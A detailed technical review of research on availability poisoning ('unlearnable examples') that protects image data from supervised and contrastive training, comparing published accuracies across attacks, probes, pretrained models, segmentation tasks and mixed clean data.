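The worst-case accuracy of a poison is the highest accuracy that any trainer on the list reaches on clean test pictures. This is the worst case for the owner, who wants the accuracy to be low.

On CIFAR-10, each of the two basic attacks failed when the trainer switched to the other kind of learning, as in Ren and colleagues' tests. SimCLR reached 89.0% accuracy on data poisoned with error-minimising noise, compared with 91.3% on clean data. When Contrastive Poisoning was made with SimCLR, without labels, a supervised model trained on the poisoned data reached 94.5%, compared with 95.5% on clean data.

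The next table gives Wang and colleagues' main results. T-AP is Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted adversarial poisoning. SEP (self-ensemble protection) also makes adversarial noise, but uses several saved versions of the classifier instead of one. CP is Contrastive Poisoning, and the name after the hyphen is the attacker's contrastive method. UT-AAP is the untargeted form of AAP. The team made UT-AAP only for CIFAR-10 because generating untargeted noise is unstable. The contrastive columns give the range over the four methods.

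| Attack | CIFAR-10, supervised | CIFAR-10, contrastive | CIFAR-10, worst case | CIFAR-100, supervised | CIFAR-100, contrastive | CIFAR-100, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 90.7–92.3% | 95.5% | 77.4% | 63.7–67.9% | 77.4% |
| T-AP | 9.5% | 48.4–53.8% | 53.8% | 3.2% | 25.6–28.8% | 28.8% |
| SEP | 2.3% | 35.8–42.8% | 42.8% | 2.4% | 25.2–28.4% | 28.4% |
| CP-SimCLR | 94.5% | 29.2–79.5% | 94.5% | 74.7% | 7.7–30.7% | 74.7% |
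| CP-BYOL | 11.0% | 32.7–41.8% | 41.8% | 74.7% | 29.5–35.7% | 74.7% |
| TUE-MoCo | 10.1% | 51.6–60.1% | 60.1% | 1.0% | 18.6–22.3% | 22.3% |
| AUE | 18.9% | 34.5–58.2% | 58.2% | 6.9% | 11.9–19.2% | 19.2% |
| UT-AAP | 29.7% | 23.2–35.5% | 35.5% | – | – | – |

The preprint prints 58.6% as AUE's worst case on CIFAR-10, but the highest accuracy in its row is 58.2%.

Adversarial noise is an exception to the rule that label-guided poison fails against contrastive learning. Of 13 tested attacks that don't use a contrastive loss, ten left SimCLR's accuracy between 86.1% and 90.6%, while the three that use adversarial noise left it between 37.3% and 48.4%. On CIFAR-10, T-AP even led to a lower worst-case accuracy than TUE-MoCo, AUE or Transferable Poisoning (61.8%), although all three were designed to work against both supervised and contrastive learning.

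The attacks still leave a good deal of accuracy on small images. UT-AAP's 35.5% on CIFAR-10 is three and a half times chance, and AUE's 19.2% on CIFAR-100 is 19 times chance. AUE did much better on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy across all five methods ranged from 4.7% to a worst case of 7.5%, compared with 77.8% for the best model trained on clean data. The only other attack in that test, the class-targeted form of AAP (T-AAP), had a worst case of 24.8%.

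Poisoning a contrastive model also takes stronger noise than poisoning a supervised one. At a budget of 4/255, half the usual, T-AAP reduced supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.7% but SimCLR's only to 66.6%. At 2/255, SimCLR's accuracy stayed at or above 84.8% against AUE and both forms of AAP, although AUE reduced supervised accuracy to 34.5%.

Contrastive Poisoning again depended on the attacker guessing the trainer's method, since noise made with SimCLR left SimSiam at 29.2% but BYOL at 79.5%. Wang and colleagues say that AUE and AAP are more stable because they involve no contrastive method. This is true of T-AAP, whose CIFAR-10 results varied by only about four points across the four contrastive methods, but AUE's varied by nearly 24 points, more than those of TUE-MoCo or CP-BYOL.

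Worst-case accuracy also depends on which trainers are included, since adding one can raise it but never lower it. T-AAP's worst case on CIFAR-100 was 21.3%, but FixMatch, the semi-supervised method, reached 25.5% with a larger network. UT-AAP's worst case on CIFAR-10 was 35.5%, but a supervised VGG-19 reached 43.5%. Compressing the pictures as JPEGs before ordinary supervised training made the largest difference, raising accuracy from 18.9% to 84.9% under AUE and from 29.7% to 84.0% under UT-AAP. The worst cases in the table therefore apply to trainers who change their method but do not clean the pictures.

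### Whether contrastive poison harms supervised models

Two papers appear to contradict each other on whether Contrastive Poisoning works against supervised learning. He and colleagues say that it harms supervised models as well, so a trainer can't escape it by labelling the pictures, but Ren and colleagues say that it has almost no effect on supervised training.

The papers tested different versions of the attack. He and colleagues based their claim on class-wise noise, which requires labels. It left supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 10.0% and 10.2%, whichever contrastive method the attacker had used. Ren and colleagues tested noise that they describe as different for each picture and made without labels. It left supervised accuracy between 92.6% and 93.5%, compared with 93.8% on clean data.

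| Source | Form of Contrastive Poisoning | Supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Class-wise, with labels | 10.0–10.2% |
| Ren and colleagues | Sample-wise, without labels | 92.6–93.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Sample-wise, without labels | 93.5–93.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, CP-SimCLR and CP-MoCo | Sample-wise, according to the paper | 94.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, CP-BYOL | Sample-wise, according to the paper | 11.0% |

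The third row comes from the June 2024 revision of Liu and colleagues' paper introducing Transferable Poisoning. They made the noise with the same three contrastive methods. The noise made with BYOL left supervised accuracy at 93.7%.

The last row is therefore out of place. Wang and colleagues say that they focus on sample-wise attacks, and that Contrastive Poisoning needs no labels but is ineffective against supervised learning. Their CP-BYOL result contradicts the second statement on CIFAR-10 but agrees with it on CIFAR-100, where the supervised model reached 74.7%. The most likely explanation is that they used class-wise noise for CP-BYOL on CIFAR-10 by mistake. That would account for the 11.0%, which is close to the 10.1% that He and colleagues reported for class-wise noise made with BYOL. Wang and colleagues don't say so, however, and the contrastive results can't show which form they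 used, because both forms of BYOL noise do similar damage to all the contrastive methods.

If this explanation is right, every attack in the comparison that worked against both kinds of training used labels. The versions of Contrastive Poisoning made without labels lowered worst-case accuracy by one point on CIFAR-10 and by at most three on CIFAR-100.

The contrastive loss probably contributes little to the damage that class-wise noise does to supervised models. Huang and colleagues generated random class-wise patterns without optimizing any loss, and these also gave a supervised network a shortcut.

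Class-wise noise also has drawbacks for the owner. Liu and colleagues note that a trainer can remove it by averaging the pictures in a class, because every picture in the class carries the same noise. It is also fragile under contrastive learning. When He and colleagues added faint random noise to the poisoned pictures, SimCLR's accuracy rose from about 68% to 90.3% under class-wise poison, but only from 44.9% to 54.1% under sample-wise poison.

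### Alignment and uniformity gaps

Wang and colleagues looked for a property that separates the attacks that work against SimCLR from those that don't. They used the two parts into which He and colleagues had split the contrastive loss, alignment and uniformity:

$$\mathcal{A}(D)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(x))\rVert^2 \qquad\quad \mathcal{U}(D)=\log\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-2\lVert g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(z))\rVert^2}$$

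Here *g* is the encoder, with its features scaled to length 1; π and τ are random alterations; and *x* and *z* are randomly drawn pictures. The alignment loss 𝒜 is low when the two views match, and the uniformity loss 𝒰 is low when the features spread out.

They then took an encoder trained on poisoned pictures and calculated each loss for clean pictures and for poisoned ones. The alignment gap is the alignment loss on clean pictures minus the loss on poisoned ones, and the uniformity gap is the same difference for the uniformity loss. For Contrastive Poisoning, they found an alignment gap of 0.55. The gap would be roughly that size if the encoder gave both views of a poisoned picture identical features, but gave the two views of a clean picture features about 44 degrees apart.

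Suppose the encoder puts half the poisoned pictures at one point, the other half at the opposite point, and all the clean pictures at a single point. The uniformity loss is about log ½, or −0.69, for the poisoned pictures and 0 for the clean ones, so the uniformity gap is 0.69. A large gap means that the encoder spreads out the poisoned pictures more than the clean ones.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy |
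|---|---|---|---|
| Ten label-guided attacks, including error-minimising noise | 0.01–0.12 | −0.04–0.13 | 86.1–90.6% |
| T-AP | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4% |
| Untargeted adversarial poisoning | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5% |
| SEP | 0.24 | 0.25 | 37.3% |
| TUE | 0.30 | 0.76 | 48.1% |
| Contrastive Poisoning | 0.55 | 0.87 | 38.7% |
| Transferable Poisoning | 0.52 | 0.82 | 31.4% |

Across all 16 attacks, SimCLR's accuracy tended to fall as the alignment and uniformity gaps grew. Its correlation was −0.82 with the alignment gap and −0.88 with the uniformity gap, where −1 would mean an exact straight-line decrease.

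These correlations are high mainly because the attacks form two groups, one with small gaps and high accuracy and the other with larger gaps and low accuracy. The correlations within each group, calculated from the published figures, are much weaker. They are −0.61 for alignment and −0.17 for uniformity among the six effective attacks, and −0.18 and −0.36 among the ten ineffective ones. An owner can therefore use the gaps to judge whether an attack is likely to work against SimCLR, but they are a poor way to rank the effective attacks.

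The 16 attacks aren't independent evidence either, because SEP is a variant of adversarial poisoning, and both TUE and Transferable Poisoning include Contrastive Poisoning. All the results come from one dataset, one network and one contrastive method.

AUE provides somewhat better evidence, because the strength of its alterations can be varied on its own. As stronger alterations lowered SimCLR's accuracy, the alignment gap grew from 0.14 to 0.27 and the uniformity gap from 0.07 to 0.34. But the gaps don't determine the damage. At one intermediate setting, AUE had gaps of 0.25 and 0.28, almost the same as SEP's, yet it left SimCLR's accuracy at 56.7%, 19 points higher than SEP did.

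Liu and colleagues used the alignment and uniformity losses to make the poison itself. Noise made for one contrastive method had transferred badly to others, so they replaced the method's own loss with a weighted sum of these two in the revised Transferable Poisoning. They also replaced the adversarial noise with error-minimising noise and used one network for both parts of the attack.

When alignment had three times the weight of uniformity, a supervised model reached 35.9% on CIFAR-10 and SimSiam reached 17.0%. With the weights reversed, the figures were 46.0% and 11.8%. SimCLR changed by less than three points. Varying the weights is a more direct test than a correlation, and the results suggest that neither alignment nor uniformity matters most for every trainer. But the attack lowers both losses on poisoned pictures, which isn't quite the same as widening the gaps in alignment and uniformity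 between poisoned and clean pictures.

### Fitting the probe on clean or poisoned pictures

The gaps measure how differently an encoder treats clean and poisoned pictures. This difference matters most when the trainer fits the probe to poisoned pictures, as Wang and colleagues did. The probe used by He and colleagues was fitted to clean ones.

The clean probe tests whether the encoder still represents ordinary pictures well. The poisoned probe tests whether a trainer who has only the protected pictures can build a working classifier from them.

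Suppose an encoder gives each picture one number, 1 for a clean cat and −1 for a clean frog. The attacker adds frog features to the cats and cat features to the frogs, so the poisoned cats get −1 and the poisoned frogs get 1. A probe trained on the poisoned pictures learns that negative means "cat" and gets every clean picture wrong, while a probe trained on clean pictures gets them all right. If the encoder instead gives every clean picture 0, neither probe can do better than chance on them.

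Adversarial poison should behave more like the first encoder, and Contrastive Poisoning more like the second. The published figures fit this fairly well. He and colleagues used a clean probe and found that adversarial poison left SimCLR at 81.5%. Wang and colleagues used a poisoned probe and found 48.4% for the class-targeted form and 41.5% for the untargeted one. The two teams' figures for Contrastive Poisoning made with SimCLR were much closer, at 44.9% and 38.7%.

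The probe may not be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also assume that the trainer has only poisoned data, yet in their tests class-targeted adversarial poison left SimCLR at 75.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, their result is close to that of Wang and colleagues (26.2% and 25.6%). Some other difference in how the teams made the noise or trained the models must have mattered on CIFAR-10.

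Wang and colleagues argue that a poisoned probe is the right test for data protection, because a careful owner never releases the clean pictures. That is sensible if the trainer wants to recognise the owner's classes and has no other examples of them. By contrast, He and colleagues had in mind a trainer who uses the encoder for new tasks with separate labelled data. An owner who fears both kinds of trainer should judge a poison by the higher of the two probe accuracies. By that standard, the case for AUE, AAP and other adversarial poisons is weaker, because a clean probe recovers some of the accuracy they take away.

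### A second comparison with different results

Liu and colleagues remade most of the same attacks for their revision and tested them against the same five methods, plus supervised contrastive learning. The next table compares the two teams' worst-case accuracies across the five shared methods, leaving out supervised contrastive learning.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues |
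|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-AP | 53.8% | 76.7% | 28.8% | 29.0% |
| CP-SimCLR | 94.5% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 73.2% |
| CP-BYOL | 41.8% | 93.7% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| TUE-SimCLR | 79.5% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 55.4% |
| AUE | 58.2% | 64.8% | 19.2% | 63.2% |
| T-AAP | 43.3% | 48.6% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| UT-AAP | 35.5% | 41.6% | – | – |

The teams agree that Contrastive Poisoning made with SimCLR fails and that AAP works fairly well. Apart from the doubtful CP-BYOL figure on CIFAR-10, their largest disagreement is about AUE on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues found that AUE reduced the accuracy of the four contrastive methods to between 11.9% and 19.2%. Liu and colleagues found accuracies between 60.8% and 63.2%, close to the accuracy on clean data, although the noise still reduced a supervised model's accuracy to 3.4%.

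That pattern resembles ordinary error-minimising noise. AUE differs from it only in using stronger alterations, with a higher strength for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. A second team that set the strength too low would get noise that works against supervised learning and little else. This is only a guess, but the teams could easily check it by exchanging noise files.

The ranking also changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that AUE is better than AAP on datasets with more classes or larger pictures. On Mini-ImageNet, another 100-class subset of ImageNet, their worst cases were 20.4% for AUE and 43.8% for T-AAP. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with 56.8% for AUE and 33.0% for T-AAP. Their split between training and test pictures was different, but that seems too small a change to reverse the result. The 7.5% on the larger ImageNet subset therefore needs an independent test before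 an owner relies on it.

Older attacks are also hard to reproduce. Ren and colleagues reported that TUE made with SimSiam reduced SimSiam's accuracy to 35.6% on CIFAR-10, but Wang and colleagues measured 81.8% for the same combination. On CIFAR-100 the two results were much closer, at 6.2% and 10.3%.

In each comparison, the team's own attack came first. Liu and colleagues' revised attack had a worst case of 38.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the five shared methods, three points lower than UT-AAP's. Adding supervised contrastive learning raised the worst cases to 41.7% for the revised attack and 54.5% for UT-AAP. The revised attack also had lower worst cases on larger images, including 9.3% on Mini-ImageNet. But it left an ordinary supervised model with 37.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its designers gave up much of its strength against supervised learning to protect better against the other methods.

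### APBench and the case for a neutral test

A benchmark by researchers who aren't promoting their own attack could settle some of these disputes. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested 11 availability attacks in *APBench*, using common settings and a shared set of defences. Nine were designed for supervised learning, and the other two were Contrastive Poisoning and TUE.

The benchmark tested the nine supervised attacks only against supervised trainers, and Contrastive Poisoning and TUE only against SimCLR and MoCo. It therefore can't give a worst-case accuracy for any of the attacks. It includes class-targeted adversarial poisoning, on which the other teams disagree, but doesn't test it under contrastive learning.

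In the benchmark by Qin and colleagues, Contrastive Poisoning left SimCLR at 47.3% accuracy and MoCo at 53.8%, while TUE left them at 57.1% and 66.7%. This order matches earlier work by Ren and colleagues, who found that adding the class signal made TUE somewhat weaker than Contrastive Poisoning against contrastive learning.

The 2024 journal version by Qin and colleagues has the same division into nine and two. APBench's code later gained two vision transformers for supervised tests, but its contrastive script still accepts only Contrastive Poisoning and TUE. The benchmark covers only images and sample-wise noise, leaves out BYOL and SimSiam, and predates AUE and AAP.

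CUDA, another omission, makes a dataset unlearnable by applying convolutions, a kind of image filter, to its pictures. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2024) calls CUDA the most robust attack across supervised and self-supervised learning, the broader family that includes contrastive methods. The same paper finds CUDA's effect on self-supervised learning underwhelming, and says that strengthening it severely degrades image quality.

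The defence results in APBench suggest that a trainer often does not need to switch methods. Without a defence, eight of the nine supervised attacks left accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 23%. JPEG compression brought all nine to between 68.7% and 85.4%. It helped less against Contrastive Poisoning and TUE, where SimCLR and MoCo reached between 65.4% and 67.5%. AVATAR, which cleans the images with a generative model, raised those figures to between 82.5% and 84.2%.

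When switching to contrastive learning defeats the poison, part of the reason may be that it alters the pictures, rather than that it trains without labels. Contrastive learning turns some pictures grey during training. When Qin and colleagues turned all the pictures grey before supervised training, accuracy under error-minimising noise rose from 20.8% to 92.0%, but accuracy under class-targeted adversarial noise rose only from 6.3% to 11.0%. This matches the results with SimCLR, against which error-minimising noise fails but adversarial noise can survive.

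Liu and colleagues found that supervised contrastive learning, which also trains on labels, reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, compared with 18.5% for ordinary supervised learning. The noise failed even though the trainer had the labels that the noise was meant to predict.

Conversion to greyscale can't explain every attack's failure against contrastive learning. Autoregressive noise and an attack that changes a single pixel both kept supervised accuracy below 36% after Qin and colleagues turned the pictures grey. In Wang and colleagues' tests, both attacks failed against SimCLR, which reached 88.8% and 86.7% accuracy. Cropping and enlarging might have damaged the patterns, or the contrastive loss might not have trained the encoder to rely on them. A trainer could test this by using SimCLR's full set of alterations in ordinary supervised training. If accuracy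 recovered, the alterations alone would be enough to defeat the attacks.

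## Whether either kind survives pretrained models, other tasks and clean data

Most trainers in these experiments started with a randomly initialised network and had only poisoned pictures. A real company can often start from a network pretrained on a large collection, add clean pictures from elsewhere, or try to remove the noise before training. It may also want the pictures for a task other than classification.

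### Pretrained models

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network that has already learned from other data. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of whom also built Li et al.'s generator, fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, using data poisoned by six older attacks and by their own, BAIT. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures. REM is error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training, GUE comes from a generator trained as one player in a game against the trainer, and SVHN is the collection of house-number pictures.

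| Attack | Uses the pictures' labels? | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 84.10% | 55.73% | 90.96% |
| Error-minimising | Yes | 16.42% | 61.82% | 55.53% | 37.55% |
| REM | Yes | 15.18% | 74.46% | 55.22% | 76.45% |
| TUE | Yes | 10.67% | 82.72% | 55.20% | 41.15% |
| Synthetic | Yes | 13.54% | 54.20% | 36.98% | 38.91% |
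| GUE | Yes | 13.25% | 23.17% | 54.09% | 39.68% |
| Chen and colleagues' generator | No | 41.34% | 65.70% | 33.67% | 81.47% |
| BAIT | Yes | 10.18% | 14.40% | 20.77% | 14.37% |

Pretraining undid most of the damage on CIFAR-10, and four of the five older label-guided attacks had almost no effect on CIFAR-100. GUE seems to be an exception on CIFAR-10, but a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy on the same kind of poison.

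Chen and colleagues' generator is the only attack in the table that doesn't need the pictures' labels. It was the strongest of the older attacks on CIFAR-100 and the weakest of them on house numbers. It relies on CLIP's captions, which may describe everyday objects better than digits. These results don't suggest that poisons made without labels withstand pretraining consistently better or worse than those made with them.

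The comparison doesn't include Contrastive Poisoning or *Unlearnable Clusters*, whose experiments used randomly initialised models. The default noise in *Unlearnable Clusters* moves images to the wrong place in the feature space of a network trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning often starts from similar features, so the noise might also work well against fine-tuned models, but that is a guess.

A faint pattern may be easier to learn than cat ears, but a pretrained network can already detect ears or similar features, so the pattern has less of an advantage. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing a pretrained ResNet-18's layers with randomly initialized ones, a few at a time. Accuracy on clean test pictures fell steadily as they replaced more layers.

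They also measured how far the weights moved during training. Error-minimising noise kept the weights of a randomly initialised network from moving much. When a pretrained network was trained on the same kind of noise, its weights moved about as far as they did on clean data, and its test accuracy rose along with its training accuracy.

The fine-tuning was fairly gentle, with a learning rate of 0.001. The model reached only 84.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, compared with about 95% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch in other studies. Harder fine-tuning might erase more of the pretrained features and make the model easier to poison.

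### How BAIT works

BAIT stands for "Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets". It uses labels, and it gives every class its own noise pattern:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big),\quad i\neq j$$

Here *x*<sup>i</sup> is a picture from class *i*, and δ<sup>j</sup> is the pattern for class *j*. In the right-hand part, the attacker trains a pretrained surrogate in the ordinary way, on pictures of cats with the cat pattern and the label "cat". In the left-hand part, the attacker puts the cat pattern on a picture of a dog and adjusts the pattern until the surrogate classifies the picture as "cat".

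The name is slightly misleading, because the published cat images carry the cat pattern and the correct label. The attacker uses the wrong pairings only while making the noise. In Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted attack, by contrast, the published cat images carry the features of another class.

A small example suggests why the wrong pairings help. Suppose a pretrained model gives cats a score of 3 and dogs a score of −3, and its loss for the answer "cat" is log(1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>). A clean cat image has a loss of only 0.05. A pattern that adds 1 to the score lowers the loss to 0.02, so an attacker who tests the pattern on cats has little reason to strengthen it. On a dog image, the loss for "cat" starts at 3.05. Adding 1 to the score lowers it to 2.13, and adding 5 lowers it to 0.13. The attacker therefore keeps strengthening the pattern until it affects the score more than the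 animal does.

In each round, the attacker makes a temporary copy of the surrogate, trains the copy for one step, and uses it to improve the noise. The attacker then trains the surrogate itself on the new noise. The wrong answers get harder in three stages:

1. The attacker aims for the wrong class that the surrogate finds most plausible.
2. The attacker aims for random wrong classes.
3. The attacker aims for the class that the surrogate finds least plausible.

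On CIFAR-10, the first stage alone left accuracy at 23.68%. Adding the second reduced it to 20.60%, and adding the third reduced it to 14.40%.

A pretrained surrogate isn't enough to make an older attack effective. When Li and colleagues used one with error-minimising noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. BAIT worked nearly as well on CIFAR-100 with a randomly initialised surrogate, leaving accuracy at 22.83%, compared with 20.77% with a pretrained one. Most of its strength must therefore come from how it optimises the patterns.

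BAIT's noise also transferred to other images, though less strongly. Noise optimised on CIFAR-10 reduced a pretrained model's accuracy on flower images to 24.91%, while the older attacks tested left it at 43.91% or more. The same noise reduced the accuracy of a network pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes to 24.22% on 100 different ones. Both accuracies were still far above chance.

### Fine-tuning CLIP

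Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, used a much stronger pretrained model, CLIP. They fine-tuned the last part of its image encoder on CIFAR-10 and kept the rest fixed. They tested six attacks, all of which use labels. Accuracy was 90.52% with clean pictures, between 89.63% and 90.49% with five older poisons, and 86.24% with their own attack, also called FUSE.

CLIP classified 79.21% of the test pictures correctly before any fine-tuning, so the company would have gained seven points by training on pictures poisoned with the strongest attack in the test. A poison would make the pictures useless to the company only if accuracy stayed at or below 79.21%. The test didn't include BAIT, although several researchers worked on both papers.

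### Segmentation and other tasks

In segmentation, a model divides a picture into regions, for example by marking every pixel that belongs to a bed. A label such as "bedroom" applies to the whole picture, so noise that predicts that label contains little information about where the bed is.

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* found that error-minimising noise had little effect on a multi-task model trained on Taskonomy. The same experiment also tested autoregressive noise and the single-pixel attack, both of which assign patterns by class. Models trained on the poisoned data still learned useful segmentation, and performance on all four tasks, even scene classification, changed about as little as it did with random noise.

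The paper's first explanation, conflict between the tasks, seems to be only partial. Error-minimising noise computed for just two tasks also had little effect, even when the tasks were as similar as classifying objects and classifying scenes.

Qu and colleagues trained a separate model for each Taskonomy task, which largely rules out conflict between tasks as an explanation. The next table gives their results, except those for scene recognition. Segmentation is scored by mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and correct regions as a share of the area they jointly cover. Inpainting, which means filling in missing parts of a picture, is scored by FID, which is higher when the results look less like real pictures.

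| Noise | Annotation the attack uses | Segmentation, mIoU | Keypoint error | Inpainting, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.1% | 3.1 | 59.3 |
| Random | None | 39.0% | 3.2 | 60.1 |
| Synthetic | Class labels | 39.5% | 3.2 | 60.4 |
| CUDA | Class labels | 41.0% | 3.3 | 63.9 |
| UnSeg | Object outlines, during training | 36.6% | 4.9 | 61.5 |
| Qu and colleagues | Object outlines, during training | 21.5% | 16.5 | 80.4 |
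| UnSeg | Several tasks, during training | 9.2% | 5.5 | 62.7 |
| Qu and colleagues | Several tasks, during training | 7.5% | 22.5 | 133.2 |

Synthetic noise damaged segmentation no more than random noise did. UnSeg is an earlier generator designed for segmentation, and like Qu and colleagues' generator, it needs annotations only during training. The "several tasks" in the last two rows included segmentation, so those figures aren't evidence of transfer to a task the generator wasn't trained on. Neither generator was trained on inpainting, and only Qu and colleagues' noise did much damage there.

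Besides correcting the generator between tasks, they correct it for flatness. The attacker moves the generator's weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most steeply, and penalises the generator if the loss climbs sharply. They hope that a generator whose loss changes little nearby will still work on pictures that differ from its training data. With the generator trained on outlines, removing the flatness correction raised the segmentation score from 21.5% to 29.5%, and removing the correction between tasks raised it to 32.5%.

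Noise based on class labels sometimes does harm segmentation. Qu and colleagues found that synthetic noise cut the standard quality score for panoptic segmentation from 51.9 to 11.3 on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In that task the model must name each region as well as outline it, which may give class patterns more influence. The object detection score on COCO fell only from 48.7 to 38.9 under synthetic noise, but to 3.9 under Qu and colleagues' generator.

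Li and colleagues also tried BAIT's CIFAR-10 noise on segmentation with Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. They reported five:

| Noise | Aeroplane | Bicycle | Bird | Boat | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 35.6% | 84.4% | 65.8% | 74.7% |
| UnSeg | 30.5% | 16.4% | 58.6% | 19.1% | 40.4% |
| Synthetic | 41.3% | 50.2% | 63.3% | 46.9% | 57.1% |
| BAIT | 40.0% | 49.0% | 60.4% | 44.6% | 53.5% |

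BAIT did slightly more damage than synthetic noise and much less than UnSeg. The average over the five objects fell from 68.3% to 49.5%, which leaves a usable model, but the model became better at finding bicycles with BAIT's noise. Li and colleagues list transfer to segmentation as a limitation.

None of these tests included Contrastive Poisoning or Unlearnable Clusters, and *Unlearnable Clusters* leaves tasks such as object detection to future work. The evidence suggests that an attacker does better by training on annotations from several tasks than by using class labels. It is still unknown whether an attacker who uses no annotations could do as well.

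### Unlearnable Distance

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* also proposes judging a poison by how training proceeds, instead of by final accuracy. The starting point is a measure of how strongly a layer's weights θ<sub>l</sub> affect the training loss:

$$\mathrm{SAL}(\theta_l)=\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\epsilon}\big|L(\theta_l+v)-L(\theta_l)\big|$$

This is the largest change in loss that a small change *v* to the weights can cause. The method counts a parameter as "learnable" when this value is above a threshold taken from a model trained on clean data. The Unlearnable Distance is the average number of learnable parameters during poisoned training, divided by the average during clean training. A low distance is supposed to mean that the model is learning little. On CIFAR-10, the averages per layer were 0.62 with error-minimising noise and 3.32 with clean data, so the distance was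 0.187.

The distance is a poor guide to how well the data are protected. On 100 ImageNet classes, error-minimising noise and Fowl and colleagues' adversarial noise both left accuracy at 1.20%, though their distances were 0.011 and 2.269 respectively. The paper argues that adversarial noise doesn't make data truly unlearnable, because the model keeps learning the wrong things. The distinction is reasonable for someone studying training, but the data's owner gets the same protection from both kinds of noise.

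The distance can also move in the wrong direction. A lower distance should mean stronger protection, and adversarial training lowered it for error-minimising noise from 0.187 to 0.120. But Cai and colleagues found that adversarial training restored accuracy on such data to 84.80%, almost the same as the 84.99% it gave on clean data.

Some of the published values for other networks are also wrong. The definition requires dividing by the count for a clean model of the same type, but for adversarial noise the paper always divides by the clean ResNet-18's 3.32. With the right divisors, the distance is 6.04 for a ResNet-50 (published as 1.256) and 1.69 for a vision transformer (published as 0.584). The paper's claim that this distance falls as models become more complex therefore doesn't hold. All six attacks in the benchmark use labels, so it doesn't compare them with label-free ones.

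### Mixing in clean pictures

When some of a trainer's pictures are clean, final accuracy shows little about the poison, because the clean pictures may account for most of it. A better test is how much the poisoned pictures add:

$$V=\frac{A_{\text{mixed}}-A_{\text{clean part}}}{A_{\text{all clean}}-A_{\text{clean part}}}$$

*A*<sub>mixed</sub> is accuracy with both the clean and poisoned pictures, *A*<sub>clean part</sub> is accuracy with only the clean ones, and *A*<sub>all clean</sub> is accuracy with no poisoning. *V* is 1 if the poisoned pictures are as useful as they were before poisoning, 0 if they add nothing, and negative if they do harm. The next table applies this formula to accuracies that Li and colleagues measured with a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the attacks in the table use labels.

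| Attack | Accuracy, half poisoned | *V* | Accuracy, 90% poisoned | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean part alone | 80.02% | 0 | 67.57% | 0 |
| TUE | 83.54% | 0.86 | 82.97% | 0.93 |
| Error-minimising | 83.04% | 0.74 | 77.28% | 0.59 |
| GUE | 81.79% | 0.43 | 74.50% | 0.42 |
| Synthetic | 81.48% | 0.36 | 74.91% | 0.44 |
| BAIT | 81.11% | 0.27 | 71.88% | 0.26 |

BAIT removed about three-quarters of the pictures' value in both mixtures. But the model still reached 71.88% accuracy when 90% of the data was poisoned, compared with 14.40% when all of it was. Having 5,000 clean pictures was enough to undo most of the damage.

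Zhang and colleagues report a much more harmful mixture. Their label-guided method raises the estimated Bayes error, and they tested it on CIFAR-10 with a network that had no pretraining:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All pictures, clean | 95.12% |
| Clean half only | 91.16% |
| Clean half, plus the other half with Huang and colleagues' noise | 92.51% |
| Clean half, plus the other half with Zhang and colleagues' noise | 69.68% |
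| All pictures, with Zhang and colleagues' noise | 28.12% |

Comparing 91.16% with 69.68% shows the effect of adding 25,000 poisoned pictures to 25,000 clean ones, not the difference between a poisoned dataset and a fully clean one, which would have given 95.12%. The paper describes 91.16% as "over 30% higher" than 69.68%, which is correct as a proportion, but the gap is 21.48 percentage points.

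By the same measure, *V* is 0.34 for Huang and colleagues' noise and −5.4 for Zhang and colleagues' noise. Zhang and colleagues' noise makes the poisoned pictures useless and also prevents the trainer from learning properly from other people's pictures. A trainer who could find and discard the poisoned half would return to 91.16%. That would suit an owner who only wants a company not to use her pictures.

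This result needs an independent test. No attack lowered accuracy by more than about half a point in the mixtures that Li and colleagues tried, compared with training on the clean part alone. Zhang and colleagues extend their proof to mixtures, but the proof covers only the estimated Bayes error. With all of CIFAR-10 poisoned, that estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%. An error of 24.53% would allow about 75% accuracy on pictures like the poisoned ones, so it can't by itself explain why accuracy on clean pictures fell to 28.12%.

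*Unlearnable Clusters* reports the only result for a label-free attack on a mix of clean and poisoned data. Each class in its test on pet breeds was either entirely clean or entirely poisoned, so the result doesn't show what happens when a class contains both. The poisoned classes contributed almost nothing to accuracy, and the paper concludes that only people who use the technique are protected.

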